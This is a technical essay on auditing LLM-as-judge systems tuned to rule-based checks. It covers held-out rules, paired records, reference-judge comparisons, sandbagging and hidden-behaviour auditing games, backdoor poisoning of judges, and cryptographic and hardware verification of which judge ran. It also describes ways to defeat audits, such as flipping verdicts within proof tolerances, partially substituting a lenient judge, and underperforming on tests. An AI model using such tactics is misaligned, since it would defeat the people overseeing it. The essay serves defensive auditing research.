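Even honest tuning can make a judge worse on some criteria. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) added five labelled examples per criterion to the prompts of four small judges. Agreement with the labels rose by 5 to 12 points for three of them. The fourth judge's overall agreement barely changed, but its agreement on the criterion about planted instructions rose by 43.7 points and its agreement on the one about human oversight fell by 30. The study had only 44 usable cases and margins of error near 30 points, so much of that change may be noise. Still, a developer who looked only at the criterion that improved would have thought the new prompt was better.

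An auditor therefore needs to find out whether the judge is less accurate where no rule applies and, if so, whether tuning is the cause. No published experiment seems to have tested whether an outsider can detect tuning in a judge known to have been tuned to rule-based checks. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) comes fairly close. It tests whether a correction to a judge's stated confidence, fitted on one task, still works on another, but it doesn't optimize anything against the judge.

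Four tests still look useful. Researchers have tested judges on new rules and on paired records, though not judges tuned this way, and they have compared judges' scores with a reference judge's. The case for the fourth test, looking for mistakes that the judge shares with the rules, is inferred from other work.

### New rules written after the judge is fixed

A held-out check is a rule that the developer had not seen when it finalised the judge. After the developer commits to a judge, the auditor writes rules for behaviour that only the judge had scored.

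For the invented claim, one new rule could flag any login to a service that had already refused the agent, if the password was not issued for the task. This rule would catch transcript 417. Another rule could test whether the agent obeys planted instructions. The auditor would put a harmless instruction in a document, such as one to add a certain word to an email, and a program would search the email for that word.

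New rules can be faulty too, so people should read a sample of the new rules' verdicts. The auditor then runs the old and new rules on the same transcripts and compares the share of violations that the judge caught under each. Suppose the judge caught 17 of the 18 violations found by the old rules but only 9 of the 15 found by the new ones. If the judge were equally good at catching both sets, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 3% of the time.

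The access an auditor needs depends on the rule. The login rule covers a criterion that the judge has already scored, so the saved transcripts and verdicts are enough to test it. The planted order requires new runs of the agent and query access to the judge.

Using the same transcripts matters because a judge's agreement with a rule can change even if the judge stays the same. *PROBE* (2026) describes a model trained to provoke violations from tool-using agents, with a judge supplying part of the training reward. During training, the judge's flags for changing data without confirmation rose from 133 to 302. A rule for the same violation confirmed none of them. The paper attributes the rise to the trained model learning to elicit conversations that the judge, but not the rule, counted as violations. An auditor who compared old rules on early transcripts with new rules on late ones could mistake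 a change like this for evidence that the judge had been tuned.

A drop on the new rules can have innocent explanations. The behaviour may be hard to define, which would explain why nobody had written those rules earlier and would probably make it hard to judge as well. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* reports substantial noise even in advanced models' verdicts on detailed rubrics, and that weaker models were very sensitive to prompt wording. The drop may also be ordinary overfitting, since a team that edits a prompt while looking at 18 known violations will usually do better on those 18 than on the next 15.

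The developer could respond by showing that the new rule was wrong on the disputed items, or that those items were equally hard for other judges. It could also use the new rules to improve the judge. That would be a good outcome, but the auditor would then need different rules for the next test.

A judge that passes the held-out checks may still be poor on criteria that no program can check, because every held-out check is a program. The developer may also guess what the auditor will write, since there are a limited number of ways to turn "got around a block" into code. A judge tuned to most of them would do well without being any better at recognizing the cases they miss. Held-out checks are therefore more useful for finding a problem than for ruling one out.

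The best trial of a judge so far is in *OSReward* (2026), which describes OS-Shepherd, a family of judges trained to assess agents that use computers. *OSReward* tested them on three independently built benchmarks, each with its own human-written rules, and kept all the benchmarks' tasks out of the training data. The OS-Shepherd judges were the best open ones on two benchmarks and scored close to the leading models on the third. Even the 9-billion-parameter version beat general open models up to 44 times its size. This is good evidence that training can carry over to new tasks, but weaker evidence about new criteria, because all three sets of rules appear to measure much the same thing, which is whether the agent completed its task.

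### Pairs of records that differ in one behaviour

For this test, the auditor copies a record, changes one behaviour in the copy, and runs the judge on both versions several times. The verdict should change only on the criterion that covers that behaviour. Repeating the runs prevents the auditor from mistaking random variation for a response to the change. The auditor needs query access to the judge with the developer's own prompt and settings, because a different prompt could produce different errors.

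The most useful pairs separate what the agent did from what the rule reads. Take the rule against changing files outside the assigned folder, and start from a record in which the agent behaves well:

| What the agent does in the changed record | Rule's verdict | Accurate judge | Judge that imitates the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes directly to another team's folder | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Writes through a link in its own folder that leads to another team's folder | Pass | Fail | Pass |
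| Writes to its own folder, which the log lists under another valid name | Fail | Pass | Fail |

Unlike a direct write to another team's folder, the link and the alternative name distinguish the judges, because the rule gets both wrong. Judge-only criteria have no rule to imitate, so pairs can show only whether the judge responds to the behaviour at all. For example, the auditor might pair transcript 417 with a version in which the colleague gives the agent permission to use the password.

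Mishra and colleagues tested the judges in MTVA-Bench this way. They built nine pairs of telephone calls, each with a clean version and a version with one defect, and judged every call three times. Four pairs tested the code and the judge that scores the task, and all 36 labels were as expected. In the defective version of one of these pairs, the agent's action succeeded but the caller had not consented, and the judge's verdict on the rule changed from "met" to "not met". A program that checked only whether the action succeeded would have given both versions the same result.

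The other five pairs tested the judge that rates the conversation. All 15 ratings of defective calls were as intended, and two of the 15 ratings of clean calls were one point off. But five of the 12 ratings that the defects were not meant to affect also changed. Mishra and colleagues explain that one behaviour can affect two ratings, and that they ran the test before deciding which rating each defect belongs to.

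These results show that the judges can respond to the right thing but, as the paper acknowledges, not how often they do. Even if the nine pairs were a random sample, nine successes would be compatible with failure on up to 28% of similar pairs. People also haven't yet rated the calls blind, so the judges' accuracy on the rest of the benchmark is unknown.

DREAMS includes a similar but larger test with 145 scenarios, each valid or containing one planted defect. The judge used in production raised 2 false alarms and missed 5 defects when the majority of three calls decided each verdict. The researchers had refined the judging rules with a set-up for testing scenarios, so the judge may do worse on other kinds of defects.

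Pairs that should get the same verdict are easier to write, for instance by rewording a message, but they prove less. A judge that passed every transcript would do perfectly on cloned answers. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026), the main study passed every test with cloned answers but failed both strict tests of whether the judge was useful for its purpose.

If a judge fails on a pair, the cause may be a flawed edit. The edit may have left timestamps out of order, changed two things at once, or introduced a violation so subtle that people miss it too. The auditor can reduce this risk by having people read the pairs blind before running the judge on them.

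The developer might also reply that the judge followed its instructions. If the written criterion prohibits only changes outside a listed path, a judge that approves the write through the link has applied the criterion correctly. The fault is then in the criterion, and the developer should not claim that the result shows the agent stayed within its permissions.

Good results on the pairs can also mislead, because a judge might treat an obviously artificial record more carefully than an ordinary one. Mixing the pairs with real transcripts from the developer's agent makes this less likely. Reading the judge's explanations is not a good substitute for these tests. *Context Over Content* (2026) tested whether judges change their verdicts when they know what those verdicts will mean for the model under evaluation, and found that the influence of this knowledge left no trace in their written reasoning.

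### Whether the judge repeats the rules' mistakes

A judge that has read the record independently should often disagree with a rule when the rule is wrong, but a judge tuned to the rule's verdicts may have learned to agree even then. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) similarly argues that judges trained on human labels inherit the labels' biases and inconsistencies.

People label a random sample of items that both the rule and the judge have scored, without seeing either verdict. The auditor then counts how often the judge repeated the rule's mistakes. This requires the transcripts, the saved verdicts and the labels, but no access to the judge.

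Finding the rules' mistakes could take a lot of labelling. If the rules are wrong on 1% of the 4,000 doubly scored items in the invented claim, labelling 500 items at random would find about five of the 40 mistakes. The auditor would do better to read items on which a reference judge disagrees with both the judge and the rule. Reading only the items on which the judge and the rule disagree would take less labelling than a random sample, but it would miss every mistake they share. With query access, the auditor can also write records that trigger a known fault in a rule, such as accepting expired approvals.

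Suppose the auditor finds all 40 of the rule's mistakes, and the developer's judge repeats 24 of them. The judge errs on 10% of similar items where the rule is right, so one might expect it to repeat only about 4. But these 40 items are probably harder, because whatever confused the person who wrote the rule may also confuse a careful judge. A better comparison is with a reference judge on the same 40 items. If the reference judge repeats 9 of the mistakes, difficulty probably accounts for some of the 24 but not most of them.

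There are other innocent explanations. The rubric may use the same faulty definition as the rule, or the pipeline may show the judge the rule's verdict before asking for its own. MTVA-Bench avoids the second problem by giving the judge the facts the code recorded, with the verdicts removed. Models also share mistakes that nobody trained into them. Rhodes found that every model erred in the same direction on a working credit agent's rules, claiming too often that a program could check criteria that needed judgment. The sample included only 24 such criteria, so the direction of the error is better established than its size.

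The developer can answer by pointing to the shared definition, correcting the rule and scoring the records again. A careful developer may have corrected the rules before tuning the judge, which would leave the auditor few mistakes to look for. A clean result on this test is therefore weak evidence that nobody tuned the judge.

Nobody appears to have run this test on a judge tuned to agree with rule-based checks. The closest evidence comes from the opposite case, a system optimized to satisfy a judge. In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026), the judge wrote its own answer before reading the system's. When the judge's answer was wrong, the optimized system learned to reproduce the error, and the scores still looked excellent. The study also had the judge solve each task directly and scored those answers with checks the judge never saw. An auditor could copy this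 step, because a judge that can't do a task may not grade it reliably.

### A gap measured against a reference judge

The auditor can use a reference judge from another source to estimate roughly how much harder the judge-only criteria are for any judge. The auditor collects labelled violations, some doubly scored and some judge-only, and compares how much each judge's miss rate rises from the doubly scored violations to the judge-only ones.

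Suppose the auditor has four independent samples of 200 labelled violations:

| Judge | Missed, doubly scored | Missed, judge-only | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's judge | 8 of 200 (4%) | 44 of 200 (22%) | 18 points |
| Reference judge | 10 of 200 (5%) | 18 of 200 (9%) | 4 points |

The excess gap is the difference between the two gaps:

(22 − 4) − (9 − 5) = 14 points

Each miss rate m has a sampling variance of m(1 − m)/200. Because the samples are independent, the variances add up:

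standard error = √[(0.04 × 0.96 + 0.22 × 0.78 + 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.09 × 0.91) / 200] = 0.041

The standard error is therefore about 4 points, and the 95% interval for the excess gap runs from about 6 to 22 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. With only 20 violations in each sample, the standard error would be 13 points, and an excess gap of the same size could easily arise by chance.

At the invented claim's reported rate of 4.1%, collecting 800 violations would take about 20,000 transcripts, and more if the auditor needs equal numbers of both kinds. In practice, most of the violations would have to come from tasks designed to provoke them or from records that the auditor writes. Giving both judges the same violations would halve the number needed and usually narrow the interval, but the formula above would no longer apply because the samples would not be independent.

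The auditor also needs labelled clean records. A judge that flagged everything would have no misses and no gap, so the comparison means little if one judge raises many more false alarms than the other.

How the auditor chooses the violations also matters. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) tested a production judge that checks database queries written by a language model. That judge's kappa against human labels was 0.42 on 200 random questions and 0.04, about the level of chance, on 234 harder ones. A judge built on a Qwen model reached 0.72 on the harder set. The 234 harder questions were ones that the production judge had flagged, which put it at a disadvantage, because a judge that flags every item in a set has a kappa of zero on that set even if most of the flags are right. The large apparent excess gap is therefore unreliable, and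 an auditor should select violations by human label instead.

In the same study, every new prompt tried turned a judge that flagged too much into one that flagged too little. Removing one misleading input helped most, but it raised the kappa only to 0.37. If the auditor runs the reference model with the developer's prompt, any tuning in the prompt will affect both judges and may hide the gap between them. The auditor could write a separate prompt from the published criteria and run both models with both prompts. A gap that appears with the developer's prompt on either model would suggest that the wording is the cause, and a gap that appears with the developer's model under either prompt would suggest that its training is.

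An excess gap can also arise solely because the two models have different strengths. For example, the reference judge might be unusually good at recognizing deception, and many of the judge-only criteria might concern deception. Using several reference judges from different companies would make this explanation easier to assess. The auditor should choose them before seeing any results, because someone who tries ten can probably find one that makes the developer's judge look bad. The developer can respond by proposing its own reference judges or by identifying the criteria that produce the gap.

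The developer's judge can miss many violations even when the excess gap is small. If the reference judge missed 19% of the judge-only violations instead of 9%, the excess gap would be only 4 points, about the size of its standard error, but the developer's judge would still miss 22%.

The judge's 22% miss rate matters more to the safety claim than its cause does. The judge alone caught 23 of the 41 reported violations. If all 23 are real, the corrected total is about 42 with the 4% miss rate from the doubly scored violations and about 47 with the measured rate of 22%. The claim would be false at 50, which the total would reach if the miss rate were about 28%, the upper end of the 95% interval around 22%.

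Researchers already use comparisons with a reference judge to detect a related problem. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) followed models trained to score well with an ordinary judge. During training, that judge gave them higher scores while a "gold-standard" judge began to give them lower ones. The training changed the models being evaluated, not the judge, so the study supports the comparison method but doesn't show how well that method would detect a tuned judge.

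### What training data and earlier versions add

The four tests measure how a judge behaves. An auditor with the developer's records can also find out how it came to behave that way.

The judge's training data would show whether the rules' verdicts were used as labels and which criteria had few or no examples. Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *BADJUDGE* that corrupting 1% of a judge's training data could triple the score it gave to the party that corrupted the data. Merging the weights of separately trained judges removed nearly all of the effect while keeping the judge's ordinary performance high. At a 1% corruption rate, an auditor who read a few hundred random examples would probably see a corrupted one but might not recognize it.

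Earlier versions of the judge may be the best reference judges available, because they share most of their design with the final one. Suppose the first version missed 10% of doubly scored violations and 12% of judge-only ones, while the last version missed 4% and 22%. The criteria stayed the same, so their difficulty can't explain the change. The developer may have changed other things between the versions, such as the underlying model, so the auditor would want to test the versions in between. Accuracy should not be the only measure, because a judge can also become easier to fool over time, as a model trained to check mathematical answers did in *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025).

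The selection history covers every judge and prompt that the developer tried before the final one. Wahi describes a process that would leave a useful record. In each of six rounds, the system ran a judge on expert-labelled items, measured exact matches and average error, analysed the mismatches, and edited the prompt. An auditor with these files could see what the process was optimizing. If every entry recorded agreement with the rules and none recorded accuracy on judge-only items, nobody would have noticed a drop in that accuracy.

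A good score is also weaker evidence when the developer has tried many judges. A judge that catches 90% of violations has a 15% chance of catching all 18 that the rules found. If a developer tries 20 such judges and their errors are independent, there is a 96% chance that at least one gets a perfect score. In practice the errors would probably overlap, so the real figure would be lower. Even so, an auditor who sees only the top-scoring judge would overestimate its accuracy.

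These records come from the developer, which could leave out failed attempts or claim that it never saved them. The records are more convincing when the developer kept them as it worked and the auditor can reproduce some of the scores.

### Experiments with planted faults

Auditing games, in which one team plants a fault in a model and another tries to find it, give some evidence of how much such access would help a team that did not know what was wrong. However, none of the games discussed here used judges.

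Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, had one team search for models that perform below their real ability on tests. The team received five models, two of which underperformed, and could compare them with a weaker model known to be harmless. After 160 person-hours without permission to train the models, the team had classified one of the five correctly. It had wrongly flagged all three harmless models as underperforming. A second team had given those three odd but irrelevant habits, such as switching languages. After another 80 hours with permission to train, the first team had classified two of the five correctly.

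Training helped because a single correct example restored the underperforming models to full performance. It sometimes improved the harmless models too, so improvement did not prove that a model had been underperforming. An auditor with a judge's weights could similarly train a copy of the judge on a few correctly labelled judge-only items. If the copy's miss rate fell sharply, the original judge was probably capable of better work. But an honest judge might also improve, and a tuned judge might have lost some of its ability instead of hiding it.

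*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used a larger sample of 56 models trained to have hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to users. An automated investigator made ten guesses about each model. When it could only chat with the model, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of attempts. This rose to 58.0% with the best tool, which used a second model to generate many varied prompts. Tools that read the model's internals helped on some models but did worse overall than the best tools that needed only inputs and outputs. This is mildly encouraging for auditors with query access to a judge, because more varied test records may help them more than access to the weights.

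The best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained on documents that described the planted behaviour, but it helped much less on models trained on examples of that behaviour. A judge tuned on labelled transcripts seems closer to the models trained on examples, so an auditor should probably expect the tool to help less there too.

Full records do not make faults obvious either. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) gave human auditors complete records of research projects and let them rerun experiments. The auditors reached an AUROC of 0.59 and fully identified 17% of the planted faults. The 95% interval for the AUROC was 0.37 to 0.77, which includes 0.5, the score expected from guessing. Claude Fable 5.1, which could not run experiments, reached 0.73 and identified 32%.

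Those auditors had 90 minutes of working time per project and were looking for any fault. An auditor who suspects a judge of agreeing with the rule-based checks but failing elsewhere has a much narrower question, so these success rates may understate how well that auditor would do. The false accusations are more worrying. Shenoy and colleagues calculate that if only 1% of projects were sabotaged, about 1.6% of the projects their auditors flagged would actually have been sabotaged.

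Nobody has measured the equivalent figure for the four tests. To measure it, one team would need to prepare a mixture of tuned and ordinary judges, including some whose judge-only criteria are unusually hard, and a second team would need to classify them blind. The experiment would need a fair number of ordinary judges, because even if the second team cleared ten out of ten, the true rate of false accusations could still be as high as 26%.

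## Verifying which judge ran without seeing its weights

All four tests assume that the judge the auditor queries is the one that scored the developer's transcripts. A developer could send the auditor's items to a better model and use the tuned judge for its own score. The auditor therefore needs separate evidence for three claims: that the developer used the judge it declared, that this judge was run on the records behind the safety claim, and that it scores them accurately. The methods in this section address only the first two. If the declared judge wrongly passes transcript 417, a valid proof that it ran will show only that it produced that verdict.

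### Committing to the judge

The developer first commits to a judge by publishing a hash of every file that affects a verdict: the judge's weights, its prompt and settings, the program that turns replies into scores, and the rule code. Before hashing a short prompt, the developer should add a long random number to it, because an outsider could otherwise hash likely prompts until one matched.

For a large set of records, the developer can use a Merkle tree. The developer hashes each transcript, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until a single hash, the root, remains, and publishes only the root. To show later that transcript 417 was among the 1,000, the developer reveals that transcript and about ten hashes, from which the auditor can recompute the root. The other 999 transcripts stay private.

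When the judge is a commercial model, the developer can commit only to the prompt, settings and version name, so the vendor would have to commit to the weights.

A commitment shows that a file hasn't changed, but not that anyone used it, so the developer could commit to one judge and take the verdicts from another.

### Hiding which items the auditor will check

At least one company has reportedly prepared for the questions regulators would ask. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* cites a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the keywords Japanese regulators used to search its public ad library for scams, ran the same searches, and deleted the ads it found.

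The paper calculates how few answers a company has to change to pass an ordinary audit. Its example is a fairness audit based on demographic parity. Let d be the difference between the two groups' acceptance rates, ε the largest difference allowed, and n_min the size of the smaller group among the auditor's n queries. One changed answer moves d by at most 1/n_min, so a company that would otherwise fail has to change at least

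m = (|d| − ε) · n_min

answers, rounded up. If the auditor sends 400 queries, split evenly between the groups, the company can hide an excess of one percentage point by changing two answers.

The auditor can try to catch this with canaries, which are items whose honest answers the auditor already knows. If the auditor includes k canaries, the chance that the company changes at least one of them is

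1 − (1 − q · m/n)^k

where q is the probability that the company can't recognize a canary. With two changes in 400 answers, five canaries and the paper's usual q of 0.8, the chance is only 2%.

The paper's protocol, R²esPIR, has five steps:

1. The auditor and the company agree on a candidate set of N items, which is larger than the auditor needs.
2. The company runs its model on all N items, puts the answers in a table, and sends the auditor a digest that commits it to the table.
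3. The auditor secretly selects n items at random and makes sure that they include the canaries.
4. For each selected item, the auditor sends an encrypted list with a 1 at the position it wants and 0 everywhere else. The company multiplies the table by this list without decrypting it, and returns a result that only the auditor can read.
5. The auditor confirms that the answers came from the committed table, computes the gap, and checks the canaries.

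In the fourth step, called private information retrieval, the company doesn't learn which entries the auditor read, and the auditor learns nothing about the other entries.

The company now has to make its answers look fair across the whole candidate set. The paper proves that it can pass with a probability of at least 1 − δ by changing

m = (|d_C| − ε + √(2 ln(4/δ) / n_min)) · N_min

answers, where d_C is the gap on the candidate set, N_min is the size of the smaller group in that set, and δ is the risk of failure that the company accepts. The square root is a safety margin for the random draw. The paper presents this as the number of changes the protocol forces on a company, but the proof shows only that this many are enough.

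In the paper's simulations, the candidate set is twice the size of the audit set and the company may keep half of its original gap. These are three of the seven results, with 50 canaries:

| Data and groups | Answers changed, ordinary audit | Answers changed, R²esPIR | Chance of detection, ordinary | Chance of detection, R²esPIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS criminal-justice records, by race | 39 of 1,389 | 156 of 2,778 | 68% | 90% |
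| Credit-card defaults, by gender | 38 of 6,750 | 152 of 13,500 | 20% | 36% |
| Hateful posts, by language | 7 of 18,225 | 26 of 36,450 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The improvement depends on how cautious the company is. In all seven settings, the safety margin was larger than the allowed gap, so the company could not reach the theorem's target. In the simulation it therefore erased the whole gap instead of half. A company that stopped exactly at the limit would change the same share of answers as in an ordinary audit, and the canaries would catch it no more often, although it would pass only about half the time. The table therefore probably overstates the benefit against a company willing to take some risk.

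Each retrieval query takes about 1 millisecond and 8 KiB of traffic for a 128 KiB table, and 3.6 seconds and 2.4 MiB for an 8 GiB table. These figures exclude preparation and running the model on the extra items. The protocol assumes that the auditor can make the company take part, that the candidate set represents real use, and that the auditor has the correct answers for the canaries. It does not identify the model that filled the table.

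An auditor who holds a hash of the developer's 6,000 judge-only verdicts is already protected against later changes to the sampled verdicts. Private retrieval adds secrecy, so the auditor can reuse the same items and the developer doesn't have to reveal the other verdicts.

### Adapting the protocol to a judge that writes text

The table could hold each verdict and a hash of the full reply, and the developer would reveal the reply if the auditor asked for it. If the auditor also wanted to retrieve the explanations privately, 6,000 replies of 2,000 characters would take about 12 MB, which is within the range of sizes tested, although each reply would fill many entries.

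The audit would measure a violation rate instead of a gap between groups, and the best canaries would be different. Suppose an honest run of the pipeline flagged 52 of the 1,000 transcripts in the invented claim, 34 of them because of the judge alone. The developer would need to change only three verdicts to report a rate of 4.9%. Fifty canaries chosen at random would have a 14% chance of catching this, even if the developer recognized none of them.

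A developer who is hiding violations only changes "fail" to "pass", so the auditor's canaries should be violations that the declared judge is known to flag. If the developer can't tell the canaries from real violations, it has to reverse about 3 in 34 of all the judge's flags, and an auditor with 50 canaries would catch it 99% of the time.

Random variation makes a mismatch harder to interpret. If the correct judge changes 1% of its verdicts between runs, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of 50 canary verdicts will change. The auditor should therefore pick canaries on which the judge gave the same verdict in many runs, and allow for some mismatches.

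The paper suggests getting the canaries' answers from crowdworkers or from the company's public service. For a judge, crowdworkers can supply the correct verdict, but the declared judge may give a different one even if it really ran. The auditor therefore needs the declared judge's own verdicts, from the vendor or from a second copy of the model. Canaries that the auditor writes may also look artificial, which lowers q.

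The paper mentions a stronger design that needs no shared candidate set because the company runs its model on encrypted inputs, but describes its overhead as too high for most uses. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) builds verification on this kind of private computation, and notes that the two main cryptographic approaches to it add significant overhead.

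### Running the judge on attested hardware

Another approach is to use a chip to certify what ran. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) uses a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a computer designed so that even the machine's operator cannot read or alter it. The environment starts from a public software image and creates an encryption key. The chip then signs a statement, called an attestation, that contains the key and a fingerprint of the image.

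Once both sides have checked the signature, the developer sends its encrypted model and the auditor sends encrypted test code and data. The environment runs the test without showing either side the other's files, and outputs one overall result. A second attestation, recorded in a public log, ties that result to hashes of the model, code and data.

To audit a judge this way, the developer would load the judge as the model and the parties would supply the transcripts as data. The result would then cover the first two claims, that this judge ran and that it ran on these records. Schnabl and colleagues list judge-scored benchmarks among common tests but did not try one.

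The paper's prototype ran a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary processors in Amazon's cloud because the chosen environment did not support graphics processors (GPUs). It handled 1.84 tokens (word fragments) per second, compared with 202 on a GPU, so a million tokens would take more than six days. The paper gives the extra cost over a GPU as 21.7 times, but its price table shows that this figure is for an ordinary processor without the protection. With the protection, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, about 48 times the $0.12 cost on a GPU.

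The compressed model scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on the GPU. An auditor would therefore need error rates for the compressed judge, not the original. Schnabl and colleagues expect an overhead of about five times on GPUs that support the technology, though they wrote that the technology could not yet span several GPUs.

Everyone also has to trust the chip's maker. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, hardware attestation is already available, but the vendor's guarantees for Nvidia's H100 GPU exclude sophisticated physical attacks. This exclusion matters if the machine is in the developer's building, so an auditor might prefer a third party's data centre.

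### Proving that the committed judge gave the verdict

Cryptographic proofs remove the need to trust hardware. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) proposed packaging such proofs into attestations of a model's benchmark results. The developer converts the model into a function on whole numbers, commits to the weights, and runs the function on the input. The developer then commits to the intermediate values and answers random challenges that test whether they are consistent. A developer who cheated at any step would almost certainly fail. If the proof is also zero-knowledge, the auditor learns nothing else about the weights.

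Two prototypes from November 2026 show what this costs for large models. Anthropic's FlashProve proves replies from Llama 4 Maverick, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, proves replies from smaller open models, including Qwen2.5-32B:

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion active per token | 32 billion parameters |
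| Longest text tested | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Proving speed on one GPU | About 110 tokens per second | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens, 398 seconds for 16,384 |
| Proof size | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check a proof | 17 to 21 seconds | 19 seconds for 4,096 tokens |
| Proving compared with ordinary running | 72 to 94 times the GPU time | 41 to 50 times as long |
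| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

Proof times have fallen quickly. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), Anthropic reports that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same Llama model.

FlashProve's limit of 1,024 tokens is too low for most agent transcripts, but Sable could handle many of them. Suppose each transcript, with the rubric and the judge's reply, takes 16,384 tokens, and the judge answers all six criteria at once. Proving all 1,000 verdict sheets would take 4.6 days on one GPU. If the developer first committed to all 1,000 sheets and the auditor then asked for proofs of only 100 chosen at random, the proofs would take about 11 hours.

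Sable's proofs reveal some information about the computation. Solberg estimates that closed weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs, and so recommends the system for open-weight models. This restricts judges less than it restricts a developer's main product, since many judges are open models.

A more serious limitation is that both systems prove the whole-number version of a model, which does not behave exactly like the ordinary version. Solberg found that the two versions of Qwen2.5-32B preferred the same next token at 86.3% of positions. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched FlashProve's version at every token. A developer that wants to prove its judge's verdicts therefore has to score its transcripts with the whole-number judge from the start and measure that judge's accuracy. The loss of accuracy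 may be small, since Solberg's whole-number versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on two standard tests.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) keeps the ordinary model and proves only randomly chosen pieces of its computation, allowing for rounding. The prototype took 450 seconds of GPU time with a model of only 0.6 billion parameters. Under the default settings, a provider can replace just under half of the generated tokens in a reply and still pass. Song designed the method to catch providers who save money by running a cheaper model, and says it does not protect against small changes to the output.

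That tolerance is a poor fit for a judge, whose verdict may be a single token. A developer could change "fail" to "pass" and let the genuine model justify the new verdict. Reducing the tolerance to 10% raises the number of sampled pieces from 315 to 2,073, but one changed token would still fall within it in any reply longer than ten tokens.

Other work also trades certainty for speed. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves a sample of a model's layers and reports one run on a 70-billion-parameter model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) commits to the internal values of a 7-billion-parameter model in 5.8 milliseconds and reveals a few of them on request. zkLLM, an older system that proves the full computation, took 388 seconds on the same model. The faster method depends on an assumption about how separable different models' internal values are,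 which is weaker support than cryptography gives.

### Replaying the judge on a second machine

An auditor who has the judge's weights can rerun the committed judge on the same transcripts. The results may differ slightly even if everyone is honest, because adding the same numbers in a different order can change the rounding, and a tiny change may alter the choice between two words with nearly equal probabilities.

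In a post quoted by Willison (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab attributes most of this variation to changing server load, which alters how many requests a server processes together. The company also released code meant to keep that number from affecting results.

*DiFR* (2025) turns replay into a statistical test. The provider's specification lists the weights, numerical precision, sampling settings and random seed. The verifier feeds the prompt and the provider's reply through its own copy of the model, then measures how far the reply departs from that copy's predictions. If the departure is larger than rounding could cause, the verifier concludes that the provider broke the specification. The verifier reuses the provider's reply because two separately generated texts could diverge completely after one different word.

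In *TOPLOC*, the provider saves compact fingerprints of the model's internal activations, and a second party compares them with its own. In the paper's experiments, this method caught every unauthorized change to the model, prompt or precision across several types of hardware, with no false alarms. BlockEden.xyz's *Gensyn's Judge* (2026) describes a judge that supposedly gives identical results on different hardware, which would make any mismatch suspicious.

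The auditor should look closely at the verdict word, because an average over the whole reply could hide a change there. Suppose the judge ran at temperature zero and the saved verdict is "pass". Rounding could easily explain a replay that gives "pass" a probability of 49% and "fail" 51%, but it is very unlikely to explain one that gives "fail" 99.9%.

Replay is difficult with closed judges. The auditor could be allowed to run the replay on the developer's or vendor's premises, but would then need some assurance about what the machines there were running.

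### Testing whether the replies look like the declared model's

An auditor with only query access can look for signs of substitution. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes providers that might replace a large model with a smaller or compressed one to save money. Some might do this for only a fraction of requests or evade detection when they recognize a benchmark.

In *API-TAIL* (2026), the auditor sends prompts to the service and collects the replies, then uses its own copy of the declared model to calculate how likely that model was to produce each token. But honest providers choose their own temperatures, word cutoffs and hidden system prompts, usually without documenting them. Comparing the service with a single reference set-up could therefore make an honest provider appear to have substituted another model, so the test has to allow for all of these legitimate choices.

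This method needs the declared model's weights but not the provider's cooperation. For closed models, *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) relies only on the reasoning summaries that some services display.

Such tests are less useful for judges than for chatbots. A one-word verdict contains almost no evidence of which model wrote it, so the auditor needs the judge's explanations. New queries also test only the judge running now. If the judge is an open model, the auditor could apply the likelihood calculation to the saved explanations, which would test the judge that produced the original score.

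Partial substitution is the hardest case to detect. If nine missed transcripts are enough to make the invented claim false, a developer could use a more lenient judge on those nine and the declared judge on the other 991. A test of all the replies together would probably not detect the switch.

### One sequence for the invented claim

An auditor can combine these methods. Suppose the developer used an open-weight judge and reported 41 violations in 1,000 transcripts:

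| Step | What happens | What it prevents | What is still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit to the judge | The developer publishes hashes of the weights, prompt, settings, scoring program and rules | Changing the judge after seeing the auditor's items | Committing honestly to a bad judge, or to the most flattering of 20 |
| Commit to the records | The developer publishes a Merkle root of the 1,000 transcripts and every saved verdict | Editing a transcript or verdict later | Leaving out transcripts beforehand |
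| Draw a sample and add items | Both sides contribute to a random number that picks 100 transcripts for people to label. The auditor adds 50 held-out violations and commits to their labels | Preparing for known items, or hand-picking the sample | Recognizing the added items by their style |
| Run | The committed judge scores all 1,050 transcripts on attested hardware or on the auditor's machine | Letting another model or a person answer | Breaking the hardware's protection |
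| Reveal | The developer opens the sampled records and the auditor opens its labels | Changing records or labels to suit the result | Errors that the sample happens to miss |
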